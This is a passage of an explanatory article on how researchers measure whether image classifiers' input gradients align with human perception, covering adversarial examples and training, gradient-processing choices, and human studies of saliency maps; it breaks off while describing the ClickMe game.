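# Measuring how well a classifier's input gradients align with human perception

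## What it means for a classifier's gradient to be perceptually aligned

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a number, called a class score, for each of a fixed list of categories such as "cat", "truck" or "frog". The input gradient is the direction in which the pixels would have to change to raise one of those scores fastest. For most classifiers, the gradient looks like random noise when displayed as a picture. For classifiers trained to withstand deliberate tampering with their inputs, it often shows the outlines and parts of objects, and an image changed far enough in that direction begins to resemble the chosen category. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned. They first recognised the property by eye, and for several years they had no agreed way of measuring it.

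### Classifiers and input gradients

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with ten categories, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a vector $x$ of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled between 0 and 1. Pictures from ImageNet, a much larger collection, typically enter a classifier as 150,528 numbers.

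*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard neural network classifier. The network passes an input $x$ through a series of layers, which are simple functions with adjustable weights, and the last layer produces one class score per category. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that grows when the network assigns a low probability to the correct category.

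The input gradient comes from the same calculus as training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary. If $f_i(x)$ is the class score of category $i$ and the image has $d$ pixel values, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x f_i(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_1}, \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_2}, \ldots, \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_d}\right).$$

A large positive entry in the gradient means that increasing the corresponding pixel value would raise the class score, and a large negative entry means that increasing it would lower the score. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, so it has the shape of an image and can be rescaled and displayed as a gradient map. Many authors use the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of a class score.

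### Small changes that fool a classifier

Interest in these gradients grew out of a security problem. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it. They found these changes, called adversarial perturbations, by searching for the change that most increased the network's error.

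*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to explain how small pixel changes can change a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by a weight and adds up the products to get a class score, which is positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". Each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the gradient is the list of weights. If a photograph of a cat has a class score of 0.6, lowering every pixel value that has a positive weight by 8/255 (about 3% of the brightness range, a common limit in CIFAR-10 research) and raising every other value by the same amount reduces the score by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. The score is then −0.36, so the classifier outputs "dog". Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the class score by less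 than 0.02.

The list of weights in this example need not look like a cat or a dog. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s and displayed the most damaging perturbation. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but a human observer could not readily see that it was related to 3s and 7s.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images instead of clean ones, or alongside them. In the notation of Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, the aim is to find weights $\theta$ that solve

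$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right].$$

The inner part searches for the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than a limit $\epsilon$, that most raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. In practice, projected gradient descent approximates this perturbation by repeatedly taking a small step along the loss gradient and pulling the result back within the limit if it falls outside. The outer part then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Classifiers trained this way, or by another method with the same aim, are called robust models, and classifiers trained in the ordinary way are called standard models.

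Robustness is a matter of degree. Goodfellow and colleagues used an early version of adversarial training on handwritten digits to cut a network's error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, and they remarked in passing that its weights had become more localised and easier to interpret. More than a decade later, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still judged neural networks to be far less robust than human vision.

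### How the phenomenon got its name

Tsipras and colleagues mainly studied the tendency of robust models to be less accurate on clean images, but late in the paper they also described what they called unexpected benefits of robustness. They computed the gradient of the loss for standard and robust models on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and a subset of ImageNet, and displayed the results with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The robust models' gradients followed edges and other features that matter to human viewers, while the standard models' gradients had no coherent pattern.

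They then changed images along the gradient by much more than any perturbation used in training. For robust models, the altered images often looked like members of another category, while for standard models they looked like noisy copies of the original. They argued that people ignore tiny pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them too must rely on features closer to the ones people use. This is plausible, but the evidence consisted of example pictures, with no panel of observers or numerical comparison, and they described the experiments as "only exploratory". They also credited Andrew Slavin Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez with observing this earlier, after the pair penalised large input gradients during training on digits and characters and obtained gradients that looked more meaningful to people.

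The name arrived a year later. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, wanted to know whether adversarial training itself was responsible, or whether any route to robustness would do. They turned to randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its output over many noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\varepsilon)\right].$$

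The noise $\varepsilon$ is random, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. Unlike adversarial training, the method mathematically guarantees that the smoothed classifier's prediction stays constant within a certain distance of $x$. No one can compute the average exactly, so Kaur and colleagues estimated its gradient from 20 noisy copies at each step. They used an ImageNet network and allowed a total change of length 40, which on an ordinary ImageNet input amounts to about a tenth of the brightness range per pixel value. Tsipras and colleagues had trained their ImageNet model against perturbations of length at most 1, measured in the same way.

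The smoothed network's images took on recognisable features of the target category, as did an adversarially trained network's but not a standard network's. More smoothing helped, with the procedure tending to produce one coherent object at $\sigma = 1$ but scattered fragments of the category at $\sigma = 0.25$. This is decent evidence that adversarial training is not the only cause of perceptually aligned gradients. It leaves the question in the title open, because two methods are a small sample of the ways to make a classifier robust, and the images were again compared by eye.

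### One name for three things

As the term spread, its meaning loosened. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, found that the literature had used it, or closely related claims, for three phenomena:

- gradient maps of robust models highlight the features that people consider relevant, and pass over distracting parts of the picture;
- gradient ascent on the image, which means changing the pixels along the gradient again and again to raise a class score, produces images of the target category when the model is robust, as Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, had shown;
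- averaging the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image gives a sharper map than the plain gradient does, a technique that Smilkov and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, had introduced for standard models.

Noise-averaged maps and robustness are more closely connected than they seem. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so a SmoothGrad map of an ordinary network is the plain gradient map of that network's smoothed version, the kind of classifier that Kaur and colleagues studied. The ordinary network itself is unchanged and just as easy to fool. A sharp SmoothGrad map is therefore evidence about the smoothed classifier, not the original network.

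A classifier's gradients can also be good for highlighting but poor for making images. A gradient map describes the classifier's response to very small changes around one real photograph, while gradient ascent takes many steps, each using a new gradient computed at the image produced so far. A map might trace the outline of a dog perfectly without showing how to turn the dog into a cat. The starting point matters too. Salvatore and colleagues ran gradient ascent from random noise on CIFAR-10 classifiers. A model that withstood attack on 43% of test images produced nothing recognisable, and a model that withstood attack on 71% produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer but noise for most other categories. Both models might have seemed better if gradient ascent had started from photographs.

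According to Srinivas and colleagues, Kaur's group used the term for making images with gradients, while Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, used it for gradients that highlight relevant features. The two uses overlap, however. Ganz and colleagues defined the property as a semantic match between input gradients and human perception, but they tested whether a model had it by running gradient ascent and looking at the resulting images.

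### Why measurement is hard

Researchers judged alignment by eye instead of calculating it because, according to Ganz and colleagues, no quantitative metric for it existed. Ganz and colleagues called alignment "a qualitative trait", even though they were training classifiers to have it. They added that there are "countless perceptually meaningful directions" in which one could change an image to make it look more like a given category.

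Perceptual alignment is harder to measure than accuracy, largely because test photographs come with correct labels but not with correct gradients. Suppose the task is to make a picture of a dog look more like a cat. One could shorten the muzzle, reshape the ears, or leave the dog alone and add a cat to the empty lawn beside it. Edits to separate sets of pixels are perpendicular as vectors, so their cosine similarity, the usual measure of how far two directions agree, is zero. If a researcher treats one of these edits as the correct answer, a gradient that matches another sensible edit can therefore score about as low as random noise, whose cosine similarity is also close to zero.

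Robustness and perceptually aligned gradients often occur together, and some current work comes close to treating robustness as a stand-in for alignment. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust classifiers to build a measure of distance between images, on the grounds that their gradients align with human perceptual judgments. In support, it cites Kaur's and Ganz's groups, which both judged alignment by inspecting images.

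Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared robust ImageNet classifiers directly with people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of these classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two categories each picture showed. On pictures made to set a given classifier against another, that classifier predicted individual people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, which is chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted them 85.0–86.8% of the time. The pictures were deliberately hard, but 17 robust models not used to make them still agreed with people only 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between one person and another. The experiment tested categories and not gradients, so it does not overturn what Tsipras's group saw, but it does show that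 a robust model can't safely be assumed to match human perception in general.

Another candidate is sparsity, the degree to which a few pixels carry most of the gradient. It is easy to compute and now has some theory behind it. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) analysed networks with a single hidden layer under a close relative of adversarial training. They proved that, as the amount of data and number of neurons grow and the perturbation limit shrinks, training converges to a classifier that is as accurate as possible while keeping a combination of its complexity and average gradient size low. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, gradient size is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and penalising that sum tends to push many entries to zero. This accounts for maps that look clean,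 but it does not guarantee that the remaining bright pixels fall on anything a person would consider relevant.

### Manifolds, scores and proxies

Several later measures rely on a geometric picture of natural images. Almost every possible setting of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values looks like static. Natural images are thought to lie on or near a thin, curved set called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the full pixel space. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the natural images in a single CIFAR-10 category vary in only about 10 or 20 dimensions, depending on the estimation method.

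The tangent space at an image is the set of directions in which one can take a small step and stay close to the manifold. Turning a dog's head slightly is such a step, but adding speckle is not. A random direction in $d$ dimensions has only about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of its length inside a tangent space of $k$ dimensions, or 8% when $k = 20$ and $d = 3{,}072$. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) proposed that the closer a gradient lies to the tangent space, the more structured it looks and the more it explains, because people struggle to interpret changes that lead away from natural images. They also noted that a direction can lie wholly in the tangent space, and look orderly, without having any bearing on the category. Nobody knows the true manifold of photographs, so researchers have to estimate it with another neural network.

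The score is the gradient of the log probability density of images, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, or $\nabla_x \log p(x\mid y)$ within a category $y$. It points from a given image toward more probable ones, and is not the same as a classifier's class score. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages, can estimate the score. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is the model's denoised version of a noisy image $x$ with noise of strength $\sigma$, the estimated score is $(D(x,\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$, which points from the noisy image to the denoised one.

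In measurement theory, a construct is the property one wants to measure, and a proxy is the quantity one measures in its place. Here, the construct is whether a gradient means something to people. Srinivas and colleagues wrote that they would ideally have compared a model's gradients with those of the best possible classifier, but no one has that classifier, so they used a diffusion model's score as a proxy. The comparison could mislead if the diffusion model estimates the score badly, or if people don't find even the best possible classifier's gradients meaningful.

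Researchers have also used other proxies. The most direct is to show people gradient maps and record their judgments. A related one is to change photographs along the gradient and test whether people then see a different category. Researchers interested in generating images run gradient ascent and rate the output with automatic measures built for image generators. Others compute the angle between the gradient and a reference direction, such as the score or a vector toward a typical member of the target category. Others treat the gradient map and a reference as images and use a neural network to estimate how similar they would look to a person.

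## Which gradient is being scored

A classifier with ten categories has ten class scores, and so ten input gradients at every photograph, plus those of the probabilities and the loss. Researchers also process gradients before looking at them, and some average or add up many gradients. These choices, which researchers make before measuring alignment, can change the result.

### Choosing the output

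A researcher can take the input gradient of any of four quantities. The simplest is the class score $f_i(x)$, which most papers call a logit. The second is the log probability $\log p_i(x)$, where the softmax function gives $p_i = e^{f_i}/\sum_j e^{f_j}$. The third is the usual training loss, which is the negative log probability of the correct class, so its gradient points in the opposite direction to that log probability's gradient. The fourth is $f_i - f_j$, which measures how much higher the classifier scores one class than another.

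Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that the gradient of a single class score is partly arbitrary. Suppose one adds the same function $g(x)$ to every class score. The softmax function cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{f_i+g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j+g}}=\frac{e^{g}\,e^{f_i}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{f_j}}=p_i.$$

Adding the same smooth function $g(x)$ to every class score $f_i(x)$ leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each score from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i+\nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any smooth function, one could make a classifier's score-gradient maps look like an unrelated object, such as a teapot, without changing any prediction.

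For a two-pixel picture $x=(0.75,\,0.25)$, a classifier with $f_{\text{cat}}=4x_1$ and $f_{\text{dog}}=4x_2$ gives class scores of 3 and 1, so the probability of "cat" is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%. Adding $g(x)=-4x_1+8x_2$ to both scores changes the cat score to $8x_2$ and the dog score to $-4x_1+12x_2$, which equal 2 and 0. The gap is still 2, so the probability is still 88%.

| Output | Original gradient | Gradient after adding $g$ |
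|---|---|---|
| Cat score | (4, 0) | (0, 8) |
| Dog score | (0, 4) | (−4, 12) |
| Sum of both scores | (4, 4) | (−4, 20) |
| Cat score minus dog score | (4, −4) | (4, −4) |
| Log probability of "cat" | (0.48, −0.48) | (0.48, −0.48) |

According to the cat score, only the first pixel matters in the original classifier and only the second in the altered one. The two gradients are perpendicular, although the classifiers give identical answers for every possible picture. The score difference is immune because $\nabla g$ appears in both terms and cancels. The log probability is immune for the same reason, since its gradient is a weighted average of such differences:

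$$\nabla\log p_i=\nabla f_i-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j=\sum_j p_j\,(\nabla f_i-\nabla f_j).$$

Log probabilities and losses also have weaknesses. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that a tiny, rapid ripple in the loss can greatly change its gradient. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change the derivative for pixel $x_1$ by 10. The gradient also shrinks as the classifier becomes confident. In the cat and dog example, it equals (4, −4) times the probability of "dog", so at 99.99% confidence in "cat" it would be (0.0004, −0.0004), and irregularities left over from training could be much larger. The score difference does not shrink in this way, but using it requires choosing a rival category from the 999 in a standard ImageNet classifier.

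The shrinking can be useful. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-probability gradient of an adversarially trained classifier to correct an image generator's unfinished pictures, and the correction fades once a picture reaches the right class.

The arbitrariness of class scores matters in practice because the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not constrain $g$. Srinivas and Fleuret trained several versions of one network on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 categories. The ordinary version classified 78.0% of test images correctly. A second version, trained with a penalty that made its class scores a worse description of what real images look like, classified 74.9% correctly. They then ran gradient ascent on the class scores from random starting images and had a separate classifier label the results. It assigned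 the intended category to 59.5% of the ordinary network's images but only 16.4% of the images from the penalised network. The two networks therefore had similar accuracy but class-score gradients of very different quality. The penalty may have altered more than the part the class scores share, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of $g$.

Their explanation for why class-score gradients usually have some structure is that $f_i(x)$ comes to behave like the log probability density of images in category $i$. Bayes' rule then splits the gradient in two:

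$$\nabla\log p(x\mid i)=\nabla\log p(i\mid x)+\nabla\log p(x).$$

The first term on the right concerns what separates category $i$ from the others. The second, like $\nabla g$, is the same for every category and points toward more natural-looking images. A class-score gradient can therefore look meaningful because the network has learned what photographs look like, whether or not this affects its decisions. For this reason, Srinivas and Fleuret advised against using class-score gradients to explain classifiers.

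The extra term may help when generating images. Kaur and colleagues got more convincing images by raising the target's class score than by lowering the loss. However, they judged this by eye, and the two procedures also averaged different quantities over the noisy copies (class scores in one, probabilities in the other).

A gradient and the reference it is compared with should describe the same output. Ganz and colleagues trained the gradients of class scores to match a reference for the log probability. This is legitimate because a network's class scores can equal its log probabilities, but it in effect imposes a particular $g$. On an ordinary network, the same comparison could penalise a shared component that doesn't affect its predictions.

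Srinivas and colleagues summed the class-score gradients for all ten CIFAR-10 categories and compared the total with a diffusion model's score for images in general. In this sum, $\nabla g$ appears ten times, while the parts specific to each category can partly cancel. They found no qualitative difference when they repeated the comparison using only the predicted category's gradient, which is reassuring for the networks they tested.

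### Turning a gradient into a picture

Gradient entries can be positive or negative and of any size, but a screen displays values between 0 and 1. Tsipras and colleagues clipped entries more than three standard deviations from the mean, then rescaled the result to between 0 and 1, keeping the colour channels. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), who studied classifiers of skin lesions in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, instead added up the absolute values of the three channels, capped the totals at the 99th percentile and rescaled them.

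Here are both recipes applied to a gradient with four pixels, none of them extreme enough for clipping or capping to change anything:

| Pixel | Gradient (red, green, blue) | Signs and colours kept | Absolute values added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −3, 0) | (1, 0, 0.5), pinkish red | 1 |
| B | (2, 2, 2) | (0.83, 0.83, 0.83), light grey | 1 |
| C | (−2, −2, −2) | (0.17, 0.17, 0.17), dark grey | 1 |
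| D | (0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), mid-grey | 0 |

The first picture has four different colours, while the second has three identical bright pixels and a blank one. Adding the channels without taking absolute values would make pixel A blank too, because 3 and −3 cancel.

Whether to keep the gradient's signs or take absolute values depends on the dataset. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov and colleagues noted that handwritten digits are always white on black, so a positive entry means the same thing everywhere. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one can produce opposite signs, and they found absolute values clearer. But dropping the signs loses information. *A matter of attitude* (2023) uses them to distinguish pixels where changing to white would raise the class score from those where changing to black would.

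Capping matters because a few entries are often far larger than the rest. If pixel D above had a total of 600, rescaling without a cap would reduce the other three from 1 to 0.01, leaving one bright dot on a nearly black picture. On an ImageNet map of 224 by 224 pixels, a cap at the 99th percentile gives the brightest 500 or so pixels the same value. The cap makes the rest of the map visible but hides which of those pixels matter most.

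Blurring replaces each pixel's gradient value with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Neighbouring values with opposite signs cancel if the map is blurred before the signs are removed, and reinforce each other if it is blurred afterwards. Some methods also multiply the gradient by the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues warned that this can copy edges from the photograph into the map, and that black pixels, which have the value 0, are always 0 in the result.

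Processing also changes numerical comparisons. The four-pixel gradient and its exact opposite have a cosine similarity of −1. The cosine similarity between their pictures is 0.44 after the first recipe, because rescaling adds the same grey background to both, and 1 after the second. Srinivas and colleagues made their comparison with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, but did not state how they rescaled the gradient or the score beforehand.

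The best evidence that such details matter comes from text classification. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted words that determined the correct label in the training data and checked whether gradient methods ranked those words highest. How well a method did could change significantly with details such as how it combined a word's gradient entries into one number, or whether it differentiated class scores or probabilities.

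### One gradient, many copies or many steps

Two nearly identical images can have very different gradients. Smilkov and colleagues followed one pixel's derivatives as they moved a photograph toward a noisy copy that people could not tell from the original. The derivatives fluctuated sharply along the way, although the classifier's answer stayed correct. SmoothGrad averages such fluctuations out:

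$$\hat M_i(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f_i(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

They found that noise with $\sigma$ at 10–20% of the brightness range worked well, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

The formula leaves open whether to take absolute values before or after averaging, and what to do when noisy copies leave the valid brightness range. If a pixel's derivative is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 1. With $\sigma=0.15$, a dark pixel of value 0.1 falls below zero in about a quarter of the copies, while a mid-grey pixel almost never leaves the range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range values, and reports that their share can reach 12.6%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also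 uses the name SmoothGrad for a version that keeps every copy within range and averages normalised maps.

Averaging gradients can change a classifier's alignment score. Bordt and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps had a larger part in the estimated tangent space than plain gradients on all six datasets they tested. The same was true of the gradient multiplied by the image, and of Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank or other baseline image to the input image and multiplies by the difference between the two. The highest-scoring method of the three varied by dataset.

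Where one takes the gradient seems to matter most for standard models. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at the nearest misclassified image they could find. On CIFAR-10, the difference had a length of 59.9 for a standard model and 1.23 for a robust one. Some of that gap may reflect smaller gradients in the robust model. Even so, smoothing one model's gradients and not the other's could easily distort a comparison between them.

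Gradient ascent adds gradients up instead of averaging them around one image. Each step computes

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\nabla f_i(x_t)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the image back within the permitted total change. Imagine a class score that rises with the first pixel until that pixel reaches 0.6, and only then with the second. If the first pixel starts at 0.5, the initial gradient contains nothing about the second pixel, but the accumulated change does. The choice of output matters here as well, because steps along the log-probability gradient shrink as the target becomes likely, unless the researcher rescales them.

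Different measures therefore test different objects. People who judge gradient maps see a processed version of either one gradient or an average. Tests with altered photographs and automatic ratings of generated images use the accumulated result of many gradient steps, which is already a picture. Measures of the angle to a reference direction usually use a single gradient with its signs intact. Learned similarity metrics also tend to use a single gradient, but converted to a picture.

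### What papers report

To let others reproduce a result, a paper needs to state:

- the output it differentiates, and whether the category is the correct one, the predicted one or a chosen target;
- every processing step in order, with its thresholds, and the scale of the pixel values;
- for averages, the noise strength, the number of copies, the treatment of out-of-range values and the point at which signs disappear;
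- for gradient ascent, the starting images, the step size, the number of steps and the limit on total change.

The most influential papers cover much of this, though not always in the main text:

| Work | Output | Processing | Gradients used |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SmoothGrad* | Class score | Absolute value for photographs, cap at 99th percentile | Average over noisy copies |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Loss | Clip at three standard deviations, rescale | One for maps, many steps for altered images |
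| Kaur and colleagues | Target's class score | None needed | Many steps, each averaged over 20 copies |
| Margeloiu and colleagues | Class score | Add absolute values, cap at 99th percentile, rescale | One for plain gradient maps |
| Bordt and colleagues | Predicted category's class score | None needed for the tangent-space measure | One, compared with averages |
| Ganz and colleagues | Class score in training, target's probability in testing | None needed | One in training, many steps in testing |
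| Srinivas and colleagues | Sum of class scores on CIFAR-10, predicted category's on ImageNet | Not stated for LPIPS | One |

The output is the best-documented choice. Rescaling is the worst documented, even in papers that mention it. For example, the description by Tsipras and colleagues fits two procedures. One maps the smallest and largest entries left after clipping to 0 and 1, and the other maps the clipping limits to 0 and 1. In the four-pixel example, the second procedure would turn pixel A from (1, 0, 0.5) into a much duller (0.77, 0.23, 0.5).

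## Human judgments of gradient maps

Asking people is the most direct way to learn whether gradient maps mean anything to them. Some researchers show people maps and ask which is better. Others have people mark the useful parts of a photograph without seeing a map, then calculate how closely a classifier's gradient agrees with the marks. When people rate maps, they prefer those of robust models, but the results of comparing gradients with people's own marks are more mixed.

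### Asking people which map is better

As part of their work on tangent spaces, Bordt and colleagues ran a user study with 30 unpaid students, most of whom had no experience of machine learning. The researchers asked the students to compare pairs of pictures, without mentioning explanation methods. In every trial, the students could also answer that the two pictures were similar. The comparisons took less than five minutes.

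In one task, each student saw ten blurry CIFAR-10 photographs. Each photograph came with the object's name and two maps that marked parts of the picture in red, one made from the plain gradient and the other from the gradient multiplied by the image. The researchers asked, "Which of the two images better highlights the object?" In each of the other two tasks, each student saw 20 pairs of maps for handwritten digits and answered the question "Which of the two images is more structured?" To explain "structured," the researchers showed randomly placed dots as an unstructured image and a letter "A" as a structured one. The pairs in one of these tasks were the parts of a map inside and outside the tangent space, and the pairs in the other were two randomly chosen maps of the same digit.

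| Task | Less popular option | More popular option | Remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, 300 trials | Plain gradient: 36 | Gradient times image: 217 | 47 |
| Digits, 600 trials | Part outside the tangent space: 0 | Part inside the tangent space: 580 | 20 |
| Digits, 600 trials | Map with less of its length in the tangent space: 143 | Map with more of its length there: 315 | 142 |

The score of 580 to 0 suggests that the students could tell strokes from speckle, but it is not evidence about the classifier. The tangent space came from the network that had generated the digits, so even a random direction inside it looks structured. The comparison of whole maps is more informative. The two groups of maps differed only slightly in the average share of their length that lay in the tangent space (38% and 32%), yet 69% of the answers that expressed a preference favoured the map with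 the larger share.

The object task had only 15 cases, so about 20 students judged each one. Its 300 answers are weaker evidence than answers about 300 different cases would be, because a few unusual photographs could sway the total.

All three tasks compared explanation methods or components of maps. None compared a standard model with a robust one, so the study did not test whether people prefer robust models' maps. They might, since Bordt and colleagues separately found that adversarial training moves gradients closer to the tangent space. *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (2021) also compares methods rather than models. Its best performer was GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from activity inside the network rather than from the input gradient.

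### Standard and robust models compared

For years, the claim that people find robust models' gradient maps more meaningful rested on researchers' own impressions. Margeloiu and colleagues, for example, marked in green the maps of skin lesions they found most coherent. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues noted in 2020 that such claims relied mostly on visualisations.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision plain gradient maps for 20 test images. Half the images came from CIFAR-10 and half from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Each image came with maps from three networks: a standard one, an adversarially trained one, and an adversarially trained one that also slightly blurred its internal signals. The students saw the maps in random order and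 did not know which network had produced each one.

Participants rated each map from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements: "The explanation provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision" and "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." At the end, they saw the three maps side by side and picked the most comprehensible.

| Network | Sufficient information | Trust | Picked as most comprehensible |
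|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarially trained | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarially trained, with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

This is good evidence that people prefer robust models' gradient maps, at least for small pictures, but the endorsement is modest. The typical student gave the adversarially trained network's maps a 3, the midpoint of the scale, which means they neither agreed nor disagreed that the maps were sufficient. In their comments, students often called the standard network's maps too noisy and the adversarially trained network's maps sharper but missing parts of the object's structure. Because the students had worked in computer vision, some may have known what researchers expect a good map to look like.

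The results are also evidence against using sparsity as a proxy for alignment. Bhusal and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal weight and approaches 1 when a few have nearly all of it. On CIFAR-10, the index was 0.49 for the standard network, 0.68 after adversarial training and 0.67 with blurring added. The two robust networks were almost equally sparse, yet students picked one about twice as often as the other.

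### Judging the photograph instead of the classifier

A viewer may like a map because it resembles the photograph, regardless of how the classifier used the photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that this is a real danger. They compared a trained network's maps before and after replacing its weights with random numbers. In one version, they replaced all the weights, either at once or cumulatively, layer by layer. In another, they randomised only a single layer. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change.

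Some maps barely changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, still produced crisp outlines of the object. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no classifier or training data, produced strikingly similar outlines. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that relying on visual assessment alone can be misleading.

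The plain gradient passed the test because it depends directly on the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* illustrates this with the function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, whose gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the gradient. The test has since become routine. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of classifier and reports the correlation between the maps from before and after the weights are changed.

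The objection is a serious problem for the object task of Bordt and colleagues. The map that won 217 to 36 was the gradient times the image, so it probably contained the object's shape from the image itself. The study did not include a third map, the image multiplied by random noise, which would have shown how much of the preference the image alone could produce. Bordt and colleagues accepted the general point. They argued that a good explanation must satisfy two separate conditions: it must depend on the model, which the sanity checks test, and it must reflect the structure of natural images.

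The comparison by Bhusal and colleagues is more convincing because they applied the same formula to the same photographs and varied only the network. An edge detector would have produced the same map for all three networks, so the students must have responded to a real difference between them. That difference may still have little to do with how the networks recognise objects. A robust network that responded to every strong edge, relevant or not, would also produce a tidy map.

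Two other measurements in the same paper give reason for caution. Bhusal and colleagues tested how well the maps identified the pixels behind a prediction by removing the highlighted pixels and tracking how fast accuracy fell. The standard network's plain gradient maps scored 0.22 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.20 on CIFAR-10, while the adversarially trained network's scored 0.21 and 0.23 (higher is better). Students rated the adversarially trained network's maps almost a point higher on a five-point scale, although those maps were hardly better at identifying the pixels behind a prediction. The researchers also found that adversarial training made the maps less stable in one respect, in that a slight change to the input changed them more, relative to the change in class scores. People can't notice this instability when they see only one map per photograph.

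The trust ratings are hard to defend as a measure of anything but appearance. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the standard network was right 90.9% of the time and the adversarially trained one 80.5%. Students trusted the less accurate network more. (It was far more accurate under attack, but the maps did not show that.)

People can also like maps that don't help them. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, Fel (2024) reported that maps of important regions helped real users spot a network's biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. Ratings are therefore best read as evidence of how meaningful a map looks rather than how much a person learns from it. How meaningful the maps look is also close to what Tsipras's group originally noticed.

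### Comparing gradients with maps that people made

A study can keep a gradient map's visual appeal from influencing people's judgments by never showing them the map. Participants instead mark the parts of a photograph that matter for recognising the object, and a program compares their marks with the gradient.

The largest collection of such marks comes from an online game called ClickMe, which *Learning what and where to attend* (2018) introduced. A player sees a photograph from ImageNet and moves the cursor over the parts that seem most useful. Wherever the cursor goes, the game reveals a patch of 14 by 14 pixels to a neural network, which tries to name the object from the revealed patches alone. In an earlier version, Clicktionary, both players were human, but matching them up proved too difficult beyond a few hundred images. The designers kept the network, rather than using a simple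 timer to end each round, to make the game more fun and to discourage players from marking irrelevant places.

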